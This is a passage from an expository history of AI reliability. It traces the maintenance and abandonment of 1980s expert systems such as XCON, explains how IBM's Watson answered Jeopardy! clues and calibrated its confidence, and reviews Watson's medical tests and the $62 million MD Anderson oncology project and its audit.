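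People could also check XCON's output. A technical editor who had previously done the job by hand could spot errors in a diagram. If the editor missed one, the technician building the machine from the diagram would probably discover that a board did not fit. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may get no such signal, or may get it too late. Most of XCON's mistakes would have wasted Digital's time and spare parts. It was therefore reasonable to use the program while it still made many mistakes, and problem reports from the plants then showed the maintainers what to fix.

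All of this required people, and Digital could afford them because configuration was a bottleneck and errors were expensive. Bobrow and colleagues say that the technical editors got more done and were more satisfied, because XCON took over the repetitive work. But the program that went into the plants in 1980 would not have been reliable if Digital had left it alone. Its reliability depended on supervisors who caught its errors and a group that corrected the program.

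McDermott worried that some of XCON's supporters thought of it as an ordinary program, which someone could eventually finish and free of bugs. He believed that it "will always make mistakes", as human experts do, and he was not sure that a large company would be emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

John McDermott was more optimistic by 1984, when he took part in a panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (Drew McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He told the audience that people who expected flawless systems would become better informed when they saw mistakes, and would not turn away from AI. Someone then asked for examples of successful expert systems from the past five years, since XCON was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named three outside Digital and said the company had four or five more in use. But he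 did not know how much the three outside systems' owners used them, or how much money they saved.

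## What became of the commercial expert systems of the 1980s

Many large companies besides Digital built expert systems in the 1980s, and most of the well-known ones were out of use by the early 1990s. Brittleness is the most obvious possible cause. The companies that sold expert-system software also got into trouble, but this needs a separate explanation, because a vendor could go bankrupt while its customers' programs worked well, or thrive while a customer dropped a program.

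### The $4 billion forecast

Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, reported a market researcher's forecast that yearly revenue from AI would rise from $70 million to $8 billion within ten years. In 1985, a major AI conference in Los Angeles drew over 7,500 people. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalled thousands of them trying to get into talks in theatres that seated 500 or fewer. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 expert systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*.

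Gill wrote in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) that a market predicted to be worth $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size. The prediction was probably the 1985 projection that Gaines reprints, which put AI revenue at $4,245 million in 1990. Expert systems made up only $810 million of that total. The largest item was computers for AI work, at $1,570 million.

Two later sources give an idea of what people actually spent. One is a newsletter for expert-system developers, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), which describes its methodology as "less than scientific". The other is a US Commerce Department report, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

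| Market | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, forecast for 1990 | $4,245 million | Gaines |
| Expert systems, forecast for 1990 | $810 million | Gaines |
| US sellers of expert-system tools, 1989 | $105 million | Cutter Information Corp. |
| All AI worldwide, 1993 | $900 million | *Critical Technology Assessment* |
| Expert systems in North America, 1993 | $350 million | *Critical Technology Assessment* |

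Vendors' sales made up only about a third of the $900 million, and by that measure the forecast was more than ten times too high. The rest was mostly the value of systems that companies and government agencies developed for themselves. With those included, the forecast was still nearly five times too high, even allowing three extra years. Expert systems did somewhat better than AI as a whole. By 1993, North America alone had reached over 40 percent of the forecast amount.

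### Why the vendors lost money

Vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, but most of them could not make a profit. The Commerce Department looked at four publicly traded vendors, which took in $473 million over those six years and lost $106 million.

In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis drawing on more than twenty interviews, Phillips (1999) put most of the blame on how the firms did business. Their founders came from universities, had little management experience, and were unsure whether they were selling products or consulting. Their software often did not work with customers' existing computer systems, and they sold general-purpose tools to people who lacked the expertise to use them. Some firms also depended on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language Lisp, and missed the shift to ordinary PCs.

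Phillips does not list brittleness among the main causes. The closest cause listed is the firms' failure to manage the expectations of customers and the press, which would have mattered less if the programs had met those expectations.

Even specialists misjudged the market. In early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. announced that "the AI winter is over", meaning the slump in the AI business. It expected vendors whose tools ran on mainframes, large central computers shared by many users, to do best. But the vendors in the Commerce Department's survey lost about $11 million between 1989 and 1992, and the department attributed much of this to the collapse of the mainframe business. A vendor could lose money for that reason even if its customers' programs worked well.

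### What Gill found

Gill conducted a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and gather detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill concluded that failure to meet technical or economic objectives did not explain why so many systems were short-lived. The most important factors appeared to be managerial:

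- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it
- the move from development to maintenance went badly
- the company's priorities changed.

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes a group at one company that chose packaging for cosmetics, where a bad match between product and container can discolour the product or make the package fail. The expert system did so well that the group stopped meeting to make decisions and met only to approve the program's solutions. Even so, the program fell into disuse, and the group went back to its old procedure.

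Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, later looked at how such programs affect people's jobs. Even a program that gives excellent advice can make its user's job duller. Research on job design suggests that people are more willing to use a program that gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine. In data on systems from the early and mid-1980s, Gill found that such changes were related to whether people were still using a system years later.

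Gill's 1995 survey is the best evidence on why companies gave up their expert systems, but it probably understates the technical problems. Its catalogue included only systems that had reached commercial use, so the survey could not cover programs that failed as prototypes. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's sample as systems initially reported as successes. A system could also meet its original objectives and become unreliable later, as MYCIN would have done once new antibiotics came into use.

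It is also unclear whether expert systems did worse than other software of the time. Ewusi-Mensah (1997), in *Critical Issues in Abandoned Information Systems*, found that companies of all sizes regularly cancelled ordinary software projects. These projects were cancelled during development, so their cancellation rate would not be directly comparable with Gill's figures. Without a survey like Gill's of ordinary business programs from 1987, nobody can say how much of the loss was specific to expert systems.

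Companies kept building expert systems after 1987. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97 percent of the papers had appeared since 1986. These records show that the technology was useful to many businesses, but not that the systems lasted, because people tend to write such papers while a system is new and doing well.

### Lenat's diagnosis and Cyc

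Lenat and colleagues had offered a technical diagnosis in 1985, while the boom was still under way. They thought two things held expert systems back: brittleness, and the labour of writing down the knowledge. They illustrated both with a rule that an expert might enter into a medical program:

- IF a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" AND the patient says yes, THEN the patient has X.

The rule seems sensible and works in many cases. Eventually someone traces a wrong diagnosis to a patient who lied, and the builders add an exception for subjects people lie about. They have to list these subjects, such as drug use or insanity in the family. They may forget some, and they have to update the list as new diseases become embarrassing and old taboos fade. The next wrong diagnosis may come from a patient who misunderstood the question, or from a doctor who misunderstood the answer.

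The expert overlooks these gaps because anyone who reads the rule already knows what doctors, patients and interviews are, but the program contains none of this knowledge. Lenat and colleagues pointed out that the program would apply the rule in exactly the same way if meaningless codes replaced all the rule's terms. MYCIN's inadequate advice about cholera had a similar cause.

Their remedy was Cyc, a project to write down the general knowledge that people take for granted. When the expert entered the interview rule, Cyc would prompt for the meaning of each term and record that asking a question is a kind of communication. It would already contain the conditions for successful communication, for instance that the listener understands the message and the speaker wants to convey it. By reversing each condition, it could produce exceptions to the rule, such as a patient who did not understand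 the question or did not want to give the true answer. From its knowledge about memory, it could add that the patient may have misremembered. The builders would not have to wait for a wrong diagnosis to discover each exception.

To collect this knowledge, the team planned to encode by hand about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything the articles left unstated. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader understands that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, but a program must be given the facts that the dead do not feel sad and that news of famous people travels. Between 10 and 50 people would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. The team estimated that this would take about 150 person-years, at a paragraph per person per day.

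The plan for Cyc depended on common sense being limited enough to write down. In 1985 a typical new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. If it did not, there would always be another exception to add, as with the expert systems Cyc was meant to rescue.

Cyc outlived its ten-year plan and led to a company, Cycorp, which was still in business when Phillips wrote in 1999. But Cyc did not become the common foundation for AI programs that its builders had hoped for. It also came too late to show whether common sense would have saved the expert systems of the 1980s. The team did not expect many of those systems to connect to Cyc until the mid- or late 1990s, and by then most of the systems in Gill's survey were no longer in use.

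### How narrow rules become a management problem

Gill's explanation and Lenat's can both be right, because a technical weakness may look like a management failure by the time a company gives up on a program. Nurminen and colleagues describe several cases from Nokia, where they helped build expert systems in the late 1980s.

One of these, CabCon, designed cables. Customers needed so many kinds of cable that its rules could not produce a suitable design for all of them. Engineers might have corrected the unsuitable designs, but CabCon had no graphical interface, so changing a design was clumsy. It stayed in limited, mainly experimental use until 1996. Its users had a technical reason for being dissatisfied, although a survey could fairly record this as a lack of user acceptance.

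Another system, RFT, helped engineers design radio circuits. Nokia wanted to collect design rules from its experienced engineers and share them with less experienced ones. Building a prototype was relatively easy, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem. The most successful part of RFT was its graphical interface for drawing circuits, which engineers were still using more than a decade later.

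Losing developers can also do more damage to an expert system if its rules need frequent revision. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at Du Pont, most of which were very small and built by a single developer. If that person changed jobs, there might be nobody left who understood the rules well enough to revise them. Digital was less exposed to this risk because a whole group maintained XCON.

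Even slow change would cause trouble if nobody updated a program's rules. If 2 percent of the rules go out of date each year, about 90 percent are still correct after five years without maintenance. But if a typical case uses ten rules, and the outdated ones are scattered at random, all ten will be correct in only about 36 percent of cases (0.98 to the 50th power). The program would do better than this figure suggests, because not every outdated rule leads to a wrong answer. Its users would still have good reason to stop trusting it, although it had passed its original tests and its rules had not changed since.

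This does not explain every case. DXCON, another Nokia system, configured several hundred telephone exchanges, a task much like XCON's. Some operations took half an hour, but Nokia kept using it until fixed telephone exchanges became less important to the company. Neither its retirement nor that of Darn, the Xerox program for a disk that became obsolete, is evidence of unreliability.

Companies could also limit the upkeep by choosing simple tasks. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British businesses for a government-backed computing programme, found that the expert systems in use were relatively simple in form and scope. In the United States, Cutter Information Corp. counted several thousand small and medium-sized systems doing modest jobs such as troubleshooting equipment, and only several hundred larger ones.

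Brittleness was therefore probably a cause of the boom's end, but not the main one. It explains little of the vendors' losses, and some companies dropped programs that worked. But it made many expert systems expensive to keep reliable, and a company that lost its developers or its interest could no longer keep them that way. The abandonment of most of Gill's systems is some evidence that companies often failed to provide the continuing work such systems needed, but poor evidence that the systems were unreliable when they went into use.

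Researchers were also moving away from hand-written rules. Paul Harmon edited the newsletter that announced the end of the AI winter. In *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?* (2017), he wrote that by the end of the 1980s most AI researchers had turned to approaches that seemed to offer a better chance of learning and more flexible ways to store knowledge.

### Rules under other names

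In 1990 Cutter Information Corp. also predicted that the term "knowledge-based systems" would soon replace "expert systems". Rule-based software survived under other names, often as part of larger programs. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who noticed that people stop regarding a technique as AI once they understand how it works.

Neuron Data, for example, had sold an expert-system tool called NEXPERT. It became Blaze Software and used the same technology for "business rules", which state a company's procedures separately from the rest of its software. Managers were meant to be able to write and change these rules in business language, with little help from programmers. This addressed one of the problems Gill had found, because the people who knew the procedures would depend less on the original developers.

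Some companies also went on using expert systems much as their inventors had intended. Gaines quotes an account from the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert system monitored fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks, a specialist named Phil was satisfied that its conclusions reliably matched his, and people at the plant called it "Phil in a box". It saved him 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant when it detected a problem or its assessment of a tank was uncertain.

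## Watson's Jeopardy! victory and what it measured

IBM's Watson was one of the best-known results of the move from hand-written rules to programs that learn. A core team of about 20 researchers spent nearly four years building it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which three contestants answer questions on almost any subject. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes its design, called DeepQA. In a talk of the same title, Ferrucci (2010), who led the team, called large hand-crafted models too slow, narrow and brittle.

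Jeopardy! covers too much for anyone to write it all down as rules. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 types of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. For the rest, it relied mainly on a large collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. IBM stored these in advance because Watson could not use the web during a game.

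### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* clues are statements, and contestants must identify who or what each one describes. *Building Watson* gives the example "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson first parsed the sentence, found the word that stood for the answer ("he"), and used it to work out what type of answer to look for, in this case a man.

Watson then searched its texts in several ways and collected several hundred candidate answers, including Nixon and Ford. The team accepted many bad candidates at this stage because Watson could not choose an answer its searches had missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Quick checks then cut the list to roughly 100.

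For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for passages that contained both the candidate and words from the clue. One such passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs then scored how well the evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, and it gave Nixon and Ford nearly the same score because the passage names both. Another compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage. It scored Nixon higher because the correct answer was the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon.

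*Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of slides by IBM's chief medical scientist, shows why matching words was not enough. In one example, Watson has to name the explorer whose arrival in India was commemorated by Portugal in May 1898. A passage about someone named Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating an anniversary in Portugal, shares many words with the clue and suggests the answer "Gary". Watson therefore used other scoring programs to check dates and geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, its top two candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and it ruled out Thoreau because he was born more than two centuries later.

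Finally, Watson combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the probability that the candidate was right. It learned how much weight to give each score from past clues with known answers. If its confidence in the top candidate was above a threshold, Watson pressed its buzzer. The whole process took two hours per clue on one processor, so IBM spread the work over more than 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

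### Precision and the option of staying silent

A wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* normally loses as much money as a right one wins, so the team needed more than a count of right answers. It measured the percentage of clues Watson attempted and its precision, which is the percentage of those attempts that were right. Raising the confidence threshold would make Watson attempt fewer clues but get a higher percentage of them right, if answers with higher confidence were more likely to be right.

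Suppose a program faces ten clues, and its confidence in its answers is 95, 90, 85, 75, 70, 60, 45, 35, 20 and 10 percent. The six answers at 95, 90, 85, 70, 60 and 35 percent are right.

| Confidence threshold | Clues answered | Right answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The program has the same knowledge in all three rows. With a threshold of 50 percent, it withholds three wrong answers and one right one. If its confidence scores were random, its precision would stay at about 60 percent at any threshold. Confidence scores that track accuracy are the kind of warning that would have helped the clinic with the dosing program described earlier.

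The best confidence threshold for answering depends on the consequences of an error. On a $1,000 clue, a player who is right with probability *c* can expect to win 1,000*c* dollars and lose 1,000(1 - *c*), so answering makes money on average if *c* is above one half. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that Watson's usual threshold was close to this. They calculated that early in a game a player should answer at slightly lower confidence, because staying silent gives the opponents a chance to score. By their estimate, a right answer to a $1,000 clue in the first round raised a player's chance of winning the game by about 3.25 percentage points, while staying silent lowered it by about 0.9. A wrong answer lowered it by the sum of the two, about 4.15 points, since the opponents could then try the clue. Answering was therefore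 better than staying silent when confidence was above 3.25 / (2 × 3.25 + 0.9), or about 44 percent.

In medicine, a wrong answer may do much more harm than a right one does good. If the harm were nine times as large as the good, then by the same reasoning the confidence threshold for answering would be about 90 percent, ignoring any harm from giving no answer.

To see how good Watson had to be, Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues, with a precision of 85 to 95 percent. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent with a precision of 92 percent. But these figures leave out clues that a player could have answered if somebody else had not buzzed first. Tesauro and colleagues estimated how often players tried to answer, which allows a fairer comparison with Watson. The table also includes PIQUANT,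 an earlier IBM question-answering system that the team spent four weeks adapting to *Jeopardy!*

| | Share of clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, only its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | 85% |
| Average human contestants | 61% | 87% |
| The 100 best human players | 80% | 89% |
| The ten best human players | 85.5% | 91.5% |

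Watson had improved a great deal by 2010, but it was still only about as good at answering clues as an average contestant. It kept improving until the match in January 2011.

### The match and the "Toronto" answer

Before the match, Watson won 47 of 73 practice games against ordinary former contestants. In the autumn of 2010, an improved version won 39 of 55 games (71 percent) against much stronger players, who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions.

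Watson won partly because it was very good with the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two champions all tried to answer, Watson got in first about 73 percent of the time. Three equally fast players would each get in first a third of the time. Watson was also better than people at deciding how much to bet and where on the board to look for the squares that allow bets. In simulations with the same knowledge, it won about 50 percent of games with simple strategies and 70 percent with its full set of strategies.

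Ferrucci (2013) recalls that IBM recorded the match on January 14, 2011. It aired a month later. Watson played two games against Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best human players, and finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Ferrucci remembers headlines around the world about a computer that had answered a broad range of questions better than human experts. The match is weak evidence for that claim, because speed and betting also affected the scores. Ferrucci and colleagues warned beforehand that a few games would not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions.

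The match is also famous for a mistake Watson made on the last clue of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks.

About 12 percent of clues do not state the type of answer required, and this was one of them, since it referred to the city only as "its". The category title gave the type, and a person would have ruled out a Canadian city immediately. But the team had found that titles could be useless or even misleading, so Watson treated them as weak evidence.

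Watson's confidence in Toronto was 14 percent, with Chicago next at 11 percent. On an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed in, but in the final round every player has to answer. Players bet before they see the clue, and Watson based its bet partly on how well it usually did in categories with similar titles. Tesauro and colleagues mention US cities as a subject on which its confidence was unusually low. Watson bet $947 out of $36,681, and Rutter, in second place, had only $5,400 before the clue, so the mistake made almost no difference to the match.

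Watson's "Toronto" answer is better evidence that the system could identify its likely errors than that it was unreliable, although it is sometimes cited as proof of unreliability. Identifying likely errors is one part of reliability, and Watson did it well on *Jeopardy!* clues. Tesauro and colleagues found that Watson was only slightly overconfident when its stated confidence was around 50 percent. MYCIN's certainty factors had lacked this calibration.

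### What the game supplied and a clinic does not

*Jeopardy!* made Watson's task easier in several ways:

- Each clue had one short correct answer. A patient may have several illnesses at once, and specialists may disagree about the treatment, as MYCIN's evaluators often did.
- Watson's texts could stay the same throughout a game. Medical knowledge keeps changing.
- The host announced at once whether an answer was right. Watson used this to learn what a category was about, and its accuracy rose by about 4 percent between the first clue in a category and the last. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback.
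- A wrong answer cost money in a game, and Watson could win it back on the next clue.
- Watson could stay silent on most clues. If a medical program has no answer, the patient still needs treatment.

IBM acknowledged some of these differences in February 2012, when Kohn listed the constraints of the *Jeopardy!* version, including "static content" and the need for a history of questions and answers to learn from. The second constraint matters most for reliability. Watson's confidence was accurate because the team could train it on thousands of old clues and test it on thousands more of the same kind. Nobody had a comparable collection of patient cases with an agreed correct answer for each.

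Earlier tests had shown that Watson's performance depended on this sort of training. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from TREC, a research competition with simpler wording than *Jeopardy!* Watson got about 35 percent of them right, compared with more than 50 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues. After the team added components from two older systems and retrained it on TREC questions, its TREC score rose above 60 percent. The adaptation took only a few weeks, which was a good sign for IBM's plans, but it worked because TREC also supplied short questions with known answers.

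### The first medical test

*Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* reports IBM's first published test of Watson in medicine, which resembled the quiz show. The questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition that the American College of Physicians runs for medical trainees. The answer to one question was APC, the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease.

Eliot Siegel, a doctor at the University of Maryland who helped train Watson, described how the team adapted it for medicine in slides published by NIST, the US standards agency. The team gave Watson medical textbooks, journals and guidelines. It used 5,000 Doctor's Dilemma questions to teach Watson how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It also added programs that analysed medical language using a standard list of medical terms.

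William Hersh, who studies medical search systems at Oregon Health & Science University, reviewed the results in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine* (2013). The team tested Watson on 188 new questions. The right answer was among its top ten for 49 percent of them before the adaptation and 77 percent after it. This is a large improvement, but the measure is more lenient than precision on *Jeopardy!*, where only the top answer counted. A doctor would still have to recognise the right answer in the list, and even after the adaptation, the list did not include it for about 43 questions.

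Hersh also pointed out that the paper did not compare Watson with other systems. He typed its three sample questions into Google, and each time the right answer appeared in the top result. Three questions are too few for a proper comparison, and outsiders could not make one because the researchers did not publish the 188 test questions. The researchers had not tested whether Watson told doctors anything new or changed their decisions.

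The team's medical partners knew that much work remained. Siegel's slides compare Watson to a medical student who needs book learning, a model of how the body works, and experience with real patients' records. Those records turned out to be a mess. Doctors repeatedly pasted in the same text, used inconsistent abbreviations and misspelled words. They added problems to a patient's list but rarely removed resolved ones, and some lists contained contradictions. Siegel writes that the Watson team was really surprised by how primitive the records were. Watson would also need a way to represent how symptoms change over time, which INTERNIST-I had lacked 30 years earlier.

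### From questions to patients

IBM researchers, including Ferrucci, later tested Watson on medical cases. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, explain that a single document usually contains the answer to a quiz question, whereas a diagnosis may require facts from several. In one of their cases, a woman with diabetes and failing kidneys has low haemoglobin and normal-looking blood cells. Low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, the kidneys produce the hormone erythropoietin, and a lack of erythropoietin causes this type of anaemia. A program has to combine these facts, each from a different source, to conclude that the woman probably lacks erythropoietin.

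The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions of the kind medical students practise on. The medically adapted Watson got 42 percent right, compared with about 20 percent for guessing and 31 percent for a simple text search. WatsonPaths, a new system that split each case into smaller questions for Watson and combined the answers, got 48 percent. On the questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, Watson got 54 percent and WatsonPaths 64 percent.

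Watson scored lower partly because it gave weight to irrelevant details. It treated everything in a question as potentially relevant, which is reasonable for a one-sentence clue but not for a long medical record. WatsonPaths had trouble with details too. Its programs for picking out and linking important facts found only 65 percent of what medical students had marked, and 71 percent of what the programs picked out was correct.

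Lally and colleagues also confirmed that good confidence estimates depend on representative questions with known answers. They didn't have enough questions of this kind to represent the smaller questions that WatsonPaths generated, so they used Doctor's Dilemma questions instead. These differed in important ways. For example, a Doctor's Dilemma question has only one correct answer, while a question like "What causes hypertension?" has many.

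WatsonPaths still had to be adapted to work without a list of possible answers. Lally and colleagues considered it most important to develop an application that could explain its answers to doctors and get their help with tasks that were difficult for it. Explanation matters because a doctor who sees only an answer and a percentage has little chance of noticing that the program has misread the record.

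### What IBM promised

IBM began promoting Watson for medicine long before it had these results. Right after the match aired, it announced a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance. According to the press release, as reported by MDedge, the product could help doctors make a diagnosis by rapidly scanning "all the related texts", including prior cases and the latest knowledge in journals. Watson could search a large library quickly, but the library had to contain the right material, and a fast search did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

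Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) also describes a demonstration IBM gave that year. As Watson received more information about a patient, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut, its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease. Its final confidence was 73 percent. The demonstration showed how Watson could revise a diagnosis, but a single case could not show whether diagnoses given with 73 percent confidence were correct about 73 percent of the time. Even if they were, about 27 of every 100 would be wrong.

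In another set of slides from 2012, "IBM Watson goes to work in Healthcare", Kohn listed better clinical outcomes among the possible benefits. He introduced the list with "What if", so this was a hope rather than a finding. That June he told health workers in Minnesota that Watson would help them make better decisions, not make decisions for them. MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) reported the talk and added that Watson was still far from being able to do the job in a clinic.

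IBM's statements were often more careful than the excitement about Watson suggested, but they gave the public little evidence to judge Watson by. Hersh complained in 2013 that most of what he could find about it was news articles and press releases, including some with claims that it had "graduated medical school".

Four years after the match, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the predicted revolution in medicine had not yet happened. By then IBM had applied Watson to cancer care, with a project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and a product called Watson for Oncology that recommended treatments.

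## Watson at MD Anderson Cancer Center

MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston that belongs to the University of Texas System, signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The two built the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program that used Watson to suggest treatments for cancer patients. *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (Goldberg and Ong, 2017) reported that the hospital spent $62.1 million on the program. The hospital never put it into clinical use. The spending is fairly well documented, but there is much less documentation of how well the program worked.

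### What the tool was meant to do

The hospital wanted to share its specialists' knowledge with doctors who see few cases of a particular cancer. DiNardo, a doctor involved in the pilot, gave Forbes an example. A leukaemia patient whose white cell count has fallen very low may need antibiotics as a precaution. Doctors at MD Anderson know this because they see hundreds of such patients. The program would alert doctors at less expert hospitals, who might not know it.

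*MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered by IBM Watson* (2014), a short abstract by the project team, lists four functions:

- reading a patient's records and summarising the case
- suggesting treatments, including any of the hospital's clinical trials that the patient qualified for
- warning of adverse events and suggesting supportive care
- helping researchers find groups of similar patients and form hypotheses.

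Doctors could click on a suggested treatment to see the articles or patient data behind it, along with Watson's confidence in each source.

For the first function, Watson had to work out the patient's situation from messy records like those Siegel described. It had done nothing like this on *Jeopardy!*, where it received each clue as a finished sentence. Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project, later said that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought". *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, reports that her team spent countless hours on the task.

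### The leukaemia pilot

The team began with one group of blood cancers, the lower-risk myelodysplastic syndromes, and added five types of leukaemia after eight months. In October 2013 MD Anderson (2013) announced that it would show a prototype. The following month, the hospital told patients in *The future of cancer treatment and research* that its doctors would soon be using the program. Ten of its oncologists were then trying it out on real patients' data, but nobody was yet treating patients on its advice.

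In February 2014 the hospital asked the U. T. System Board of Regents (2014), which governs the university, for up to $15 million from donations to take the project further. The agenda paper describes the initial results as positive and says the pilot proved the tool feasible. The next step was to try it at a few community practices, through partners such as Banner Health in Phoenix. The paper says the hospital still had to find out whether doctors outside a specialist cancer centre would be willing to use it.

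The 2014 abstract gives the only detailed figures from the leukaemia work. The team trained the program on 400 past cases and tested its choice of standard treatment on 200 leukaemia cases. It was accurate 82.6 percent of the time, where "accurate" meant that it agreed with the decision of MD Anderson's own physicians. This rate of agreement with doctors is called concordance.

It is hard to say whether 82.6 percent agreement is good, because some of the disagreements may have been cases where either treatment was reasonable. MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed with one another, so a program that agreed with specialists more than 80 percent of the time might be doing as well as another specialist would. To find out, the team would have needed a second group of doctors to recommend treatments for the same 200 cases, as Yu and colleagues arranged for MYCIN. A program that agrees with MD Anderson's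 doctors may also do worse in Phoenix, where doctors keep their notes differently.

The abstract also reports that the program gave a wrong answer with high confidence 2.9 percent of the time, and a right answer with low confidence 0.4 percent of the time. If these are shares of the same total as the 82.6 percent accuracy figure, the program was wrong 17.4 percent of the time but highly confident in only a sixth of those errors. A doctor could then have caught most of the mistakes by concentrating on its low-confidence suggestions. This would count in favour of its reliability, and would matter more than its accuracy.

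These figures can't be percentages of the 200 test cases, because 0.4 percent of 200 is less than one case. The team must have been counting something more numerous, perhaps individual treatment suggestions. The abstract doesn't give the totals or the cutoff between high and low confidence.

### Better at suggesting treatments than at reading records

About two years after adding the other leukaemias, the team extended the project to lung cancer. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, published in 2018, reports later results based on the past records of about 1,000 patients for whom the researchers had established the right answers.

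Besides precision, the results include recall, the share of the correct items that the program found. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 of 90–96% |
| Extracting facts that do, such as the sequence of past treatments | F1 of 63–65% |
| Suggesting approved treatments | 99.9% recall, 88% precision |
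| Finding clinical trials the patient qualified for | 97.9% recall, 96.9% precision |

The weak result is in the second row, an F1 score of 64 percent for identifying when patients had received which treatments. If precision and recall were equal, the program would have missed 36 of every 100 of these facts, and 36 of every 100 it reported would have been wrong. This was progress since INTERNIST-I, but it was still far from something a doctor could use without rereading the record.

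The Oncology Expert Advisor based its suggestions on the profile it had built of each patient, so a suggestion that fit the profile could still be wrong for the patient if the profile was inaccurate. For example, if the profile left out a drug that had failed to stop the patient's tumour from growing, the program might recommend that drug again.

The treatment results are much better. The review *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records* identifies them as results for lung cancer. The program left out almost no appropriate treatments, but about one in eight of those it listed was inappropriate. According to the review, the program could also accommodate changes to the list of approved treatments, which would have made it easier to keep up to date.

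The researchers concluded that they had demonstrated technical feasibility, which seems fair. These results all measure capability on old records, so they don't show what would happen when a busy doctor used the program with a new patient.

### What the auditors looked at

The University of Texas System audited the project in the autumn of 2016 and published the results on January 31, 2017. By then IBM had received almost $40 million and the consulting firm PwC more than $21 million, according to CIO, a magazine for technology managers. PwC's job was to write a business plan, connect the program to the hospital's databases and help test it at other hospitals.

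Most of the findings concern how the hospital bought these services. Fierce Biotech reported that the hospital had put only one of seven service agreements out to competitive bidding and that its IT department had not approved the project. Fees were "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval". CIO reported that the auditors examined six purchases made without competition, worth $51.4 million in total, and that two lacked the required formal justification.

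CIO also writes, probably with some exaggeration, that almost all of the money for IBM and PwC was spent without board approval. The agenda paper for the U. T. System Board of Regents records that the board approved the leukaemia contract in February 2013, a year before the request for $15 million. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a scathing commentary on the project, puts the cost of adding the five leukaemias at $14 million and says that the board approved the outside testing too. If Dinsmore is right, the board had approved nearly half of the total.

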